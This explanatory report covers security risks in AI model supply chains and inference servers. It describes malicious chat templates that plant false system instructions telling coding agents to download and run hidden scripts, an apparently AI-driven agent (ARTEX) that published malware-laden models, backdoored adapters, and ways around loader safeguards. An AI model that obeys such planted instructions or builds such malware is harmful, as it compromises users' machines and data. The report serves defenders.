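The loader never runs the hidden program, so an attacker needs another way to start it. The chat template can provide one.

### Two campaigns in November 2026

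On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that Malspark found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The accounts presented all five as models without refusals, which have a large audience on Hugging Face.

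An account called Mir2k uploaded two of them, on 22 and 24 November. Both had clean chat templates and an 11-megabyte Windows trojan after the weights. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the attacker had compressed the trojan to remove its recognisable signature.

On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates with ones containing an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. If the user copied and ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam images, and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency.

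An engineer who checked the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it, but could have downloaded the malicious version in an update the next day. Earlier downloads also contained the trojan, though not the template that would lead someone to run it.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model for security professionals. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction that any agent with PowerShell access should download a script and run it in a hidden window. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so nobody has established what it did.

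The question "What is my excess?" would have triggered this template, but the script would never have started because the insurer's assistant can't run commands. An engineer who tried the same model at home with a coding agent would have been in much more danger, especially if she let the agent run commands without asking her.

According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November. By then, their download count had reached 2,807. A day later, KIberblick found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads. It found that the file's cryptographic fingerprint matched Malspark's.

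### Five in 226,310

Of the repositories Malspark scanned, 226,310 contained GGUF files. The share it found to be malicious is:

5 ÷ 226,310 ≈ 0.000022, or about 22 per million

The true rate is probably higher. A scan on one day misses repositories that the hub has already removed and templates that an attacker hasn't switched on yet. It can also miss a well-disguised template. The five that Malspark found contained commands to run, which are suspicious in a chat template, but a template that made a model give wrong medical answers would need only a sentence or two of ordinary English.

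But the five made up only about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories, so an engineer who downloaded ten at random would have had roughly a 1 in 4,500 chance of getting one of them. People don't choose models at random, so the risk was higher for those who wanted an uncensored model and lower for almost everyone else.

The title of Düzgün's report mentions more than 2,400 victims, but the report explains that the number of downloads is not the number of people. One person can download a file several times, and many downloads of the Mir2k models probably happened before the templates changed. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) stresses that loading the files did nothing; a user had to run the command or let an agent run it. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

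An earlier scan found no malicious templates. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a study for the software company Splunk, examined the templates of the 156,838 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. Most were duplicates, which left about 50 to inspect by hand. Hodgkinson called the risk plausible but "currently unexploited".

At November's rate, Hodgkinson should have found three or four malicious models. He found none, which suggests that the attacks are new, but the evidence is weak because two accounts were responsible for all five of November's malicious models. He also downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, enough to read the template but not to detect a program at the end.

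### Custom code that runs with permission

Developers sometimes publish a model whose design the standard libraries don't support yet, along with Python files that build it. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, is supposed to run such files only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The library then runs the files named in the model's configuration before it reads any weights. The code has the same access to the machine as the person who loaded the model, and storing the weights in the safetensors format doesn't restrict it.

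Attackers made money from this setting in autumn 2026. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, as Antipov reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026). The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. The code installed a cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

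The most popular of these repositories had 28,412 downloads and contained no model. Hugging Face's scanners, including those from Protect AI and JFrog, did not flag it. They look for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the repository used an ordinary Python script to install a miner. After Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts, the attacker published 19 more repositories within days.

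Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. That is about 16 cents for each of the more than 32,000 downloads, so most downloads probably didn't lead to a machine that mined for long. In one case, nine machines that seemed to belong to the same cluster started mining together and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

An AI agent tried a similar attack on 24 November. JFrog traced it to ARTEX, an AI system for cyberattacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Criminals were already using ARTEX agents to steal passwords and the certificates companies use to sign software, as Ofonagoro reported in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (2026).

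The agent published a fake Llama model with three ways to run malicious code: custom Python files, pickle files and a chat template designed to escape the restrictions on what templates can do. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the last two by default, so users with up-to-date software would have been exposed only if they turned on `trust_remote_code`. Some inference servers run templates without those restrictions and would have been exposed even with that setting off.

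The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine and saved them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. This theft is hard to spot because a server that loads models normally contacts the hub. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's machine and leaked the agent's API key and database password.

Five hours later, the same account published another fake model. It contained only code, with no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

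Attackers can avoid the setting by getting people to run a file themselves. In May 2026, someone copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and added `loader.py`, a program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows (HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026)). The Hacker News (2026) reported that the copy reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Someone had probably inflated that number to make the page look trustworthy, so a high download count is poor evidence that a model is safe.

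### When the safeguard itself failed

Until March 2026, turning `trust_remote_code` off did not always stop a model's code from running. An attacker could add a field called `_attn_implementation_internal` to the model's configuration file and point it to their own repository. When someone loaded the model, Transformers downloaded that repository's code and ran it without a warning.

SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) lists Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as affected, on machines that also had the `kernels` package. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0, so it is safest to treat all of them as vulnerable. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, estimates that people downloaded the affected versions 232 million times in six months. That figure indicates how widely the flaw spread, but not how many people loaded a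 malicious model.

Pluto told Hugging Face about the flaw in February, and version 5.3.0 fixed it on 4 March. The library now blocks that field from reaching the vulnerable code and asks for consent before it loads outside code of this kind. But the public entry for the flaw did not appear until 24 May, and Pluto published its findings on 4 June. For more than eleven weeks after the fix, an engineer who relied on public vulnerability lists would have had no reason to hurry the update. According to longform.social, people were still downloading vulnerable versions in June.

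Many companies had made this setting part of their security policy. If the insurer's hosting contract had required the setting to stay off, the hosting company could have followed the contract exactly and still let an attacker in. A better clause would also have required the hosting company to update the library promptly whenever its developers fixed a security flaw.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, had similar faults. It checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded the code in a later one, as Mascellino explains in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026). An attacker who changed the configuration between the two steps could get code past the check. The gap lasted only about 0.3 seconds, but some users of a popular model would probably be loading it during that time.

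Another of the faults did not depend on timing. When the user didn't ask for any custom code, the library inserted Python's null value, `None`, in place of the missing filename and looked for a file called `None.py`. If an attacker had put a file with that name in the repository, the library ran it, and the safety check did not detect it.

Hugging Face fixed these faults on 1 May in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran Security, which found them, also reported a similar flaw in Transformers and says Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged it.

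## Inference servers and the safeguards around the model

Even if every file the insurer downloaded is clean, its engineers still depend on the inference server, which reads those files, keeps members' questions in memory and accepts requests over a network. A fault in the server can leak data or change an answer. The server also runs only what the engineers give it, so it lacks the filters and monitoring that the model's developer uses around its own copy.

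### What the server does with many requests at once

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides setting up an inference server into three phases. An engineer installs the engine, which is the core of the server, converts the model to a form the engine can use, and then starts the service. At startup the engine reads its settings, loads the weights and opens a network port for requests.

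Most of the complexity comes from serving many people at once. A graphics processor spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and fetching all 8 billion to produce one member's next token would be wasteful. The server therefore groups several members' requests into a batch and calculates a token for each in one pass.

It also stores intermediate results. To produce a new token, the model needs two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. The server keeps them in a key-value cache (KV cache) so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In a typical model of the insurer's size, with 32 layers, 1,024 numbers in each list and two bytes per number, one token takes up:

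32 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

If the insurer's standing instruction is 1,500 tokens long, its cache takes up about 197 megabytes. When fifty members chat at once, fifty identical copies would take up almost 10 gigabytes, so many servers store one copy and share it across all fifty requests. The server then has to track which parts of the cache each request may use.

Large models also have to be split across machines. At two bytes each, 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors can hold. The machines then exchange messages for every token.

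Each of these steps takes something on trust:

| Step | What the server relies on |
|---|---|
| Loading a model | The weight file, the template and any custom code |
| Reading a request | The settings sent with it, such as a required answer format |
| Batching and caching | Its own records of which memory belongs to which request |
| Splitting work across machines | Messages from other machines on the network |
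| Managing jobs and adapters | Whoever can reach the port, unless the operator has restricted access |

Liu and colleagues give examples of inference servers that accepted requests without checking them properly. A malformed setting made llama.cpp hang without warning, and vLLM crashed when users requested answers in certain structured formats.

Sharing hardware adds a risk that the server can't control. SC Media describes LeftoverLocals, a flaw found by the security company Trail of Bits. The flaw let one user of a shared graphics processor read data that another user had left in its memory, including parts of an LLM conversation. The insurer rents its machine, so it should find out whether anyone else uses the same processor.

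### What the makers leave to the operator

vLLM's *Security* documentation for version 0.16 describes all communication between machines as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. The warning covers the messages that machines exchange while sharing a calculation and transfers of the KV cache. The server computes that cache from members' questions, so the cache should have the same protection as the questions.

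Operators can find it hard to isolate a network if they don't know what the software has opened. *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), an entry in OSV, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in vLLM when it runs on several machines. In every such deployment, the main machine opened a messaging channel on all its network interfaces. Only one way of splitting a model used the channel, so an engineer who had chosen another way would have had little reason to look for it. The entry gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

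Ollama, a popular program for running models on a laptop or office machine, also leaves access control to the operator. *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, Elastic's documentation for an alert in its security software, notes that Ollama has no built-in authentication. Strangers who reach an exposed server can copy its models, send it prompts and use its hardware. If the insurer's engineer opened her home copy to the internet so that a colleague could try it, anyone else who found it could use it too.

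### ShadowRay

This arrangement went badly for users of Ray, software that companies use to train and serve models on a cluster (a group of connected machines). Ray's dashboard accepts jobs, and a job can be any command. Until November 2025, Ray had no authentication of its own, so anyone who could reach the dashboard's port could run commands on the cluster.

In late 2023, outside researchers reported five problems to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth was Ray's lack of authentication, which the company did not consider "a vulnerability, or even a bug" (*Update on Ray CVEs*, 2023). Ray is designed to run code that users send it, and Anyscale expected operators to keep strangers off the network. The company promised to add authentication later as an extra layer of security.

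Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, reported in March 2024 that attackers had been exploiting the gap for at least seven months. It named the problem ShadowRay. The oldest trace of an attack dated from 5 September 2023, before the researchers' findings became public.

The attackers had copied password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that a thief can try to crack. The machines also exposed database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some held Hugging Face tokens that an attacker could in principle have used to overwrite a trusted company's published models with tampered ones, although Oligo did not report that anyone had.

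Most attackers seem to have wanted to use the hardware. Most of the clusters Oligo identified were already running cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave an intruder remote control. One attacker ranked 148th out of 3,216 in a group of miners who pool their work.

The size of the campaign is less clear. Oligo reports thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, which is consistent because a cluster contains many machines. It valued the machines and computing power that might have been compromised at almost a billion dollars, but this does not measure losses. At the highest rental price Oligo quotes, $858,480 a year for one machine, a billion dollars would rent only about 1,165 machines for a year. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors.

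Anyscale responded by calling the clusters "misconfigured" and releasing a tool that tests whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. It warned that the tool could miss an exposed cluster, because a firewall might forward traffic through a port it had not tested.

### The second campaign

In November 2025, Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported that other attackers had been using the same gap, possibly since September 2024. The attackers submitted a job to an exposed dashboard, then used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine in the cluster. The program counted the processors and took about 60% of them, and left the rest for the owner's work so that nobody would notice quickly. It also shut down rival criminals' cryptocurrency miners.

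Infected machines checked GitLab, a site where programmers share code, for new instructions every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and by 10 November the attackers were using GitHub instead. When they lost that page a week later, they opened another the same day. Some of their code had comments of the kind an LLM writes, including one that seemed to answer a request from the attackers.

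Lumelsky and Elbaz found more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, though they give the figure as more than 230,000 elsewhere in their report. Oligo had seen only a few thousand in early 2024. The researchers had confirmed only some of the exposed servers as vulnerable or compromised. Others were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers, and publicity around the first campaign may have led people to set up more of them.

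Three days after that report, Anyscale announced built-in authentication for Ray. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) described authentication as a layer that had been missing from Ray's security. The feature arrived in version 2.52.0, almost two years after Anyscale had promised it. Operators had to switch it on themselves, after which every request must carry a token that works like a shared password.

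According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on authentication by default for clusters on a single machine, but one common way of starting such a cluster still works without a token and only prints a warning. From version 2.61, Ray requires a token on every cluster unless the operator opts out.

### Whether the missing authentication was a flaw

Anyscale reasonably argued that if a program is meant to run whatever code it receives, the network is the real barrier, and an outsider who can send it code has already got past it. Anyscale also feared that a password would give users a "facade of security" and lead them to neglect their firewalls. Ray's documentation still supports this concern, since the token is sent as readable text over an unencrypted connection and never expires.

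But Anyscale's position depended on operators knowing about the danger. The industry experts Oligo spoke to had not heard that the dashboard could run jobs. Oligo also found that ready-made setups, including Ray's official guide for Kubernetes (a system for managing clusters), made the dashboard listen on all network connections. This removes one of the barriers Anyscale was relying on, though it doesn't by itself put the dashboard on the internet.

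The dispute also affected who received a warning. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, is labelled "Disputed", and many security scanners skip disputed entries. Google's database didn't list the flaw in early 2024, though it did by late 2025. A company could therefore scan its Ray cluster and get a clean report even though the cluster was open to anyone.

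A later flaw showed that even a careful user could fail to meet Anyscale's condition of a trusted network. A developer who runs Ray only on her laptop, with no outside connections, still has a browser inside that network that loads pages written by strangers. Ray tried to block requests from web pages by checking a label that browsers attach, but Firefox and Safari let a page change the label. A malicious page or advertisement in either browser could change the label, trick the browser into mistaking the attacker's site for the developer's own machine, and run commands on the laptop.

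The US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix it. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, notes that version 2.52.0 had fixed it in November 2025. He also recommends turning on token authentication, because a web page can't read or guess the token.

On balance, the critics have the better case. Anyscale was right that a password can't replace a firewall, but that is a reason to use both, as the company now advises. The argument that safety depends on use doesn't excuse the old default either. Anyone can install a server and test whether it runs commands without a password, and the result will be the same whether the server is used for a poetry generator or a claims assistant.

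vLLM's developers made a similar choice about a narrower problem. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* concerns the way an older version of the engine, V0, handled messages between machines. The developers decided not to repair it because V0 had been off by default for some time and the fix would have meant extensive changes. They told anyone still using it across several machines to secure the network. This is easier to defend than Ray's old default, since they expected few people to use that arrangement and the newer engine did not have the problem.

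Programmers also copy code between projects. In 2025 the company that discovered ShadowRay found that the same unsafe message-handling code had been copied into several inference engines. If the messages use pickle, anyone who can send one can run code on the receiving machine. An integrator who switches engines to avoid such a flaw may find it in the new one too.

### What goes wrong in inference engines

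ShadowRay was an access problem, but inference engines also have bugs that affect authorized users. Liu and colleagues examined 929 bugs in five engines: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They randomly sampled the bugs from reports that each project had closed by December 2024 and spent more than 500 hours classifying them.

| Symptom | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The engine crashes | 603 | 65% |
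| It gives unexpected output | 122 | 13% |
| A feature doesn't work | 107 | 11% |
| It is much slower or uses more resources than expected | 53 | 6% |
| It stops responding | 35 | 4% |
| It makes an error without any sign of one | 12 | 1% |

A few bugs had more than one symptom, so the numbers add up to 932. Most of these bugs are not security flaws. The study shows which kinds of bugs people report rather than how often an engine fails. Silent errors probably make up more than 1% of bugs, because people can report only what they notice.

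Some bugs let one user's request affect another's. In llama.cpp, for example, requests running at the same time shared a variable that controlled how the engine chose the next token. Liu and colleagues attribute 39 bugs to poor handling of simultaneous work.

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searches for this kind of fault by fuzzing, which means sending a program many varied inputs to see what breaks. The tool varies the timing of groups of requests, including cancellations, and checks for crashes, delays and changed answers. Each request is valid by itself, so an attacker would need only an ordinary user's access to trigger such a fault.

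They ran the tool on vLLM and SGLang, another widely used engine, for eight hours each. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, although their breakdown by type adds up to only 13. The engines' developers confirmed 10, and two received entries in the public register of vulnerabilities.

The most worrying fault for the insurer involved the KV cache. Under certain timing, the server reused old cache data from one request while answering another. The researchers gave the model maths problems with known answers, first alone, then alongside a normal request, and then alongside one that triggered the fault. Its answers were stable in the first two conditions. In the third, it sometimes gave a wrong number in a fluent, normal-looking reply. In other cases it rambled or stated an answer before reasoning.

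An attacker could not control what the wrong answer said. When the researchers replaced the text of the triggering request with something unrelated, the damaged answers stayed exactly the same. This makes the fault less useful for a targeted attack, but a request that happened to run beside a member's could still change the answer she gets about her medicine. The engineers would not find the fault by asking their test questions one at a time.

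Another fault let one user block nearly all other users' requests to vLLM. Before the attack, eight simulated users completed 3,618 requests and typically waited 12 milliseconds for the first token. An attacker then repeatedly sent one kind of valid request, never more than one at a time, for 47 minutes. During that period, only 16 of the other users' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error, and service returned to normal when the attacker stopped.

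SGLang crashed when requests for the base model and two adapters arrived in a particular pattern while memory was nearly full. The tool found the pattern in about two minutes, and replaying it crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. Because the crash came some time after the requests that caused it, the server's records showed normal activity until it failed, and an operator might restart the server many times without learning why.

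These experiments mostly used a very small model so that the tests would run quickly, and the researchers selected the timing. The results don't measure how often ordinary traffic triggers the faults, but they show that developers need to test servers with many simultaneous users, which benchmarks of a model's answers don't do.

### Familiar weaknesses in newer software

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) looked at 295 security advisories that mentioned LLM components and were published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. The advisories cover libraries and agent programs as well as servers. Code injection, in which a program runs text from outside as code, was the most common weakness, with 24 cases. There were 22 cases of unsafe deserialization, and two closely related forms of command injection had 22 and 19 cases.

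These are all old problems, and the researchers found no new kind of programming error specific to LLM software. This is fairly good news for server requirements, because security testers already know how to look for such errors. But it doesn't help with every risk. When the researchers examined 100 of the advisories by hand, they judged that 20% involved giving a model too much power to act and 18% involved prompt injection. The standard records have no field that shows whether a model was involved.

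Supply-chain risks were the largest group, at 44%. A server depends on many third-party packages, and in March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, which many LLM applications use to call models from different companies through a single interface. Such a package handles the access keys for each company and the questions and answers that pass through it, so tampering with it could expose an integrator even if its model and server are sound.

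### Safeguards that stay with the developer

As with GLM-5.3, the weights come without the screening and monitoring on the developer's own service, and without the developer's system prompt, the standing instruction for how the model should behave.

| Safeguard | Where it is | What an integrator gets with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | In the weights | All of it, until fine-tuning or an adapter weakens it |
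| System prompt | Text added to each conversation | Nothing, unless the template contains a default |
| Input filter | A separate program before the model | Nothing |
| Output filter | A separate program after the model | Nothing |
| Monitoring | Records and software on the developer's service | Nothing |

This can easily mislead an integrator. Suppose the insurer's engineers try the model on its developer's website and ask about paracetamol and wine. They get a careful answer and attribute the caution to the model, when it may have come from a system prompt they couldn't see or a filter that blocked the first reply. The same question to their own server could get a very different answer, even though the weights are identical, nobody has tampered with anything, and every part works as its maker intended.

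A missing filter can make a large difference. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 questions about medicines and members ask 200 a month. If an output filter catches 90% of dangerous answers, the expected numbers reaching members are:

without the filter: 200 × 0.01 = 2 a month

with the filter: 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 a month, or about one every five months

The real benefit might be smaller because the filter may also miss subtle mistakes that the model makes, especially if the filter is a smaller model trained on similar text.

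The engineers also have to decide when the filter checks a reply and what happens if the filter crashes. Chat applications often show each word as the model produces it, so a member may read a dangerous dose before the filter has seen the whole sentence. The insurer can hold the reply back until the filter has finished, but then the assistant seems slower. If the filter crashes, the application could keep sending unchecked replies, and perhaps nobody would notice. Stopping replies would annoy members, but it is probably the better choice for questions about medicines.

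The filter and the standing instruction are usually part of the application in front of the server, so anyone who can reach the server's port directly bypasses both. An exposed server therefore undermines safety as well as security, because a stranger can use the insurer's model without the restrictions the insurer added.

Monitoring is harder to replace than a filter. A large developer sees requests from millions of people and can notice the same trick in many accounts, while the insurer sees only its own members' requests. The insurer's records would also contain health information, so it can't keep everything and let anyone search it.

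An integrator who rents access to an open model from a cloud company faces the same uncertainty. The company may add its own filters, offer them as an option or run the model without any, and the integrator can't tell which from the model's name.

### Different answers from the same weights

Even with identical safeguards, two servers can produce different answers from the same model. In seventeen of the bugs that Liu and colleagues studied, the output changed with the engine, its optimisations or the hardware, although the users had turned off all randomness. In one case, vLLM's answers differed from the original model's because of an error in vLLM's code for encoding each token's position in the text.

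Converting a model for a new engine or compressing it can also damage it. In one case, TensorRT-LLM produced wrong tokens because the converted model and the engine used different number formats. In eight others, the conversion tool gave no warning and produced a faulty model file that looked complete. One of these eight, in llama.cpp, started from a broken input file.

Some differences occur even when nothing is broken, because computers round numbers as they add them. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding. A server may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which slightly alters the probability of each token.

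Zhao and colleagues needed a way to tell such rounding from real faults. They replay a request and find the first token that differs from the original answer. They then compare how probable the replay considers each of the two tokens:

Δ = log(probability of the new token) − log(probability of the original token)

If the original token is still among the likeliest candidates and Δ is very small, they treat the difference as harmless. For example, if the replay gives the new token a probability of 0.41 and the original 0.39, Δ is 0.05, and rounding could easily have changed which token was chosen. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.001, Δ is 6.8, and something has probably gone wrong in the server.

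The same comparison could help an integrator who moves a model to another host or compresses it. But Zhao and colleagues were looking for faults in servers, and a difference they would consider harmless may still harm a member. If the two tokens are "four" and "eight" in a sentence about the maximum number of tablets a day, the dose she reads depends on how many other people are using the assistant, even if the server is working perfectly.

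## Checks that integrators can make on each part

Integrators can't make an unknown developer test an adapter, but they can check what they downloaded. The main checks are file hashes, digital signatures, provenance records, bills of materials, behavioural tests and isolation when loading. People often assume that passing one of these checks proves more than it does.

### File hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from every byte of a file. The usual kind, SHA-256, is 256 bits long, and nobody knows how to make two different files that share a hash. If the hash of the insurer's base model matches the one its developer published, the engineers have exactly the developer's file. The comparison takes a few minutes.

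The published hash has to come from a trustworthy source. Anyone who downloaded PoisonGPT from the misspelled "EleuterAI" account could have checked it against a hash on the same page and found a match. The developer's own website would be a better source.

Hashes are most useful for detecting later changes. Engineers can record the hash of every file on the day they test it and set the server to reject any file whose hash doesn't match. An engineer who had done this with a Mir2k model on 25 November would have been protected from the malicious template in the next day's update, but not from the trojan already in her copy.

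The insurer's base model came as safetensors files, with the tokenizer and template stored separately. A hash of the weights alone would not detect a change to either.

### How a poisoned file passes a signature check

A digital signature connects a hash to a person or organisation. The publisher signs with a private key that only they hold, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Suppose the stranger is dishonest and signs his work:

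1. He trains an adapter that recommends one brand of painkiller whenever a member mentions basketball.
2. He calculates the file's hash and signs it with his private key.
3. The insurer downloads the file and calculates the same hash, because nobody has changed anything.
4. The insurer's software checks the signature against his public key and reports that it is valid.

The software has worked correctly. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) makes the same point about people who repackage models, since someone who publishes a backdoored copy can sign it just as validly as an honest publisher. The signature would help only if someone else had altered the adapter after the stranger signed it, or if the insurer later needed to show who published it.

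A model's signature might not identify the signer. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, describes a common format for signing models that accepts self-signed certificates and keys with no name attached. This makes signing easy to adopt, but integrators have to know beforehand whose key to expect. The command-line tool in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* sensibly has the user enter the expected identity when checking a signature.

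The engineers also need to know which files the signature covers. For each model in its own catalogue, NVIDIA signs a single list of hashes for the weights, configuration and tokenizer. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common alternative in which publishers sign only some files, such as the weights, and people add or edit templates afterwards. A poisoned template can then pass the signature check. Signing the whole release and checking it at the time of use would prevent this, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

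Nobody seems to have published a recent count of signed models on Hugging Face. Besides NVIDIA's catalogue, OpenSSF describes a signing prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub. An older paper, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), compared Hugging Face with three software registries and found that mandatory signing increased the number of signatures and that dedicated tools improved their quality. This is some evidence that requiring signatures would achieve more than further advice.

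### From the signed model to the copy people run

A valid signature from the original developer may not cover the file an integrator runs. The developer signs the full-precision weights, but someone else often compresses them into a GGUF file. To confirm that the GGUF file came from the signed weights, an independent person would have to repeat the compression and get an identical file. Programmers can already check much ordinary software this way by rebuilding it from source. More than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical in its rebuild tests.

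Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable weight files. For up to 148 of them, someone rebuilding the file could obtain the source weights and any calibration data used in the compression. None recorded the compiler and processor settings used to produce the file, and the GGUF format has no standard place for them.

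The settings matter because of rounding. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. A processor that rounds only after both steps gets 0.0088. A difference like that can change how a program scales a block of weights, and therefore the bytes it writes.

They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, using the publisher's own weights and calibration data. Following only the instructions on the model pages, they reproduced one. After they also worked out a compiler setting and which parts of each model the publisher had compressed less, they reproduced seven on one common type of processor and five on another. Changing one compiler setting made the results agree across machines in their main tests, with no measurable loss of quality, but the new setting was still not the default in September.

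As long as rebuilding a file without tampering can give different results, someone can disguise tampering as one of those differences. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small edits could pass as ordinary rounding differences. Random edits of that kind would probably do little, but Liu and Tsai also made targeted edits, all small enough to escape their statistical tests, and the edited model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

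An exact rebuild would expose all of those edits, but it would not reveal whether the developer had poisoned the original weights, because the rebuilt weights would be poisoned in the same way.

### Provenance records

A provenance record can help engineers trace an adapter or a repackaged model back to its source. Most records are labels that the uploader typed. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted these labels for 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 29.6% of the models named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some missing base model labels are expected, because a model trained from scratch has no base model, but every model has training data.

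Even a complete record may be false. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, warns that model cards "offer no guarantees on the origin of the model". OpenSSF likewise notes that nothing shows whether a model on a hub matches what its makers intended to train.

A training record is more convincing if the training software writes and signs it during the run, as the tool in *AIBoMGen* (2026) does. Whoever trains the model could still choose bad data, but would find it harder to claim afterwards that they had used different data.

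### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is very useful when somebody else finds a fault in a component, although it doesn't test anything itself. When Hugging Face fixed the Transformers flaw that let code run without permission, an integrator with an accurate list could have looked up which version it used in a minute, instead of having to search every machine.

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries and the EU published the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI. These supplement the general list for software (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026), which CISA updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The AI list is voluntary, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

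Few organisations seem to produce these documents for AI. *AIBoMGen* attributes this to limited awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping the documents up to date, but does not report how many organisations produce them.

For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The results therefore show how much information publishers have made available in a form the tool can read, not the quality of published bills of materials.

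| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| A description that isn't placeholder text | 0.2% |

The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and the best was 68.7. Even these scores are generous, because the tool awards points for filling in its own form. A model with the lowest mark in every category would score:

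(20 × 100%) + (20 × 40%) + (20 × 71.5%) + (30 × 6%) + (10 × 50%) = 49.1

A 5% deduction for missing fields brings the score to 46.6, the lowest in the study, so a nearly blank model card still receives almost half marks.

The tool also seems to miss some information. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although Meta's model cards, for example, have an "Intended Use" section. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. Some gaps may therefore be extraction errors, but the engineers would still have to fill them by hand.

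### Behavioural tests

Tests are the only one of these checks that can tell the engineers how the assistant answers. Suppose it passes all 500 of their questions. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of a clean run would be (1 − p)^500. Setting that to one in twenty gives:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.006

The engineers can be fairly confident that the assistant fails on fewer than 6 questions in 1,000. If members ask 200 questions about medicines a month, that could still mean about one bad answer a month. This estimate holds only if the test questions are a fair sample of what members ask. They may not be, because engineers tend to spell drug names such as "paracetamol" correctly and members may not.

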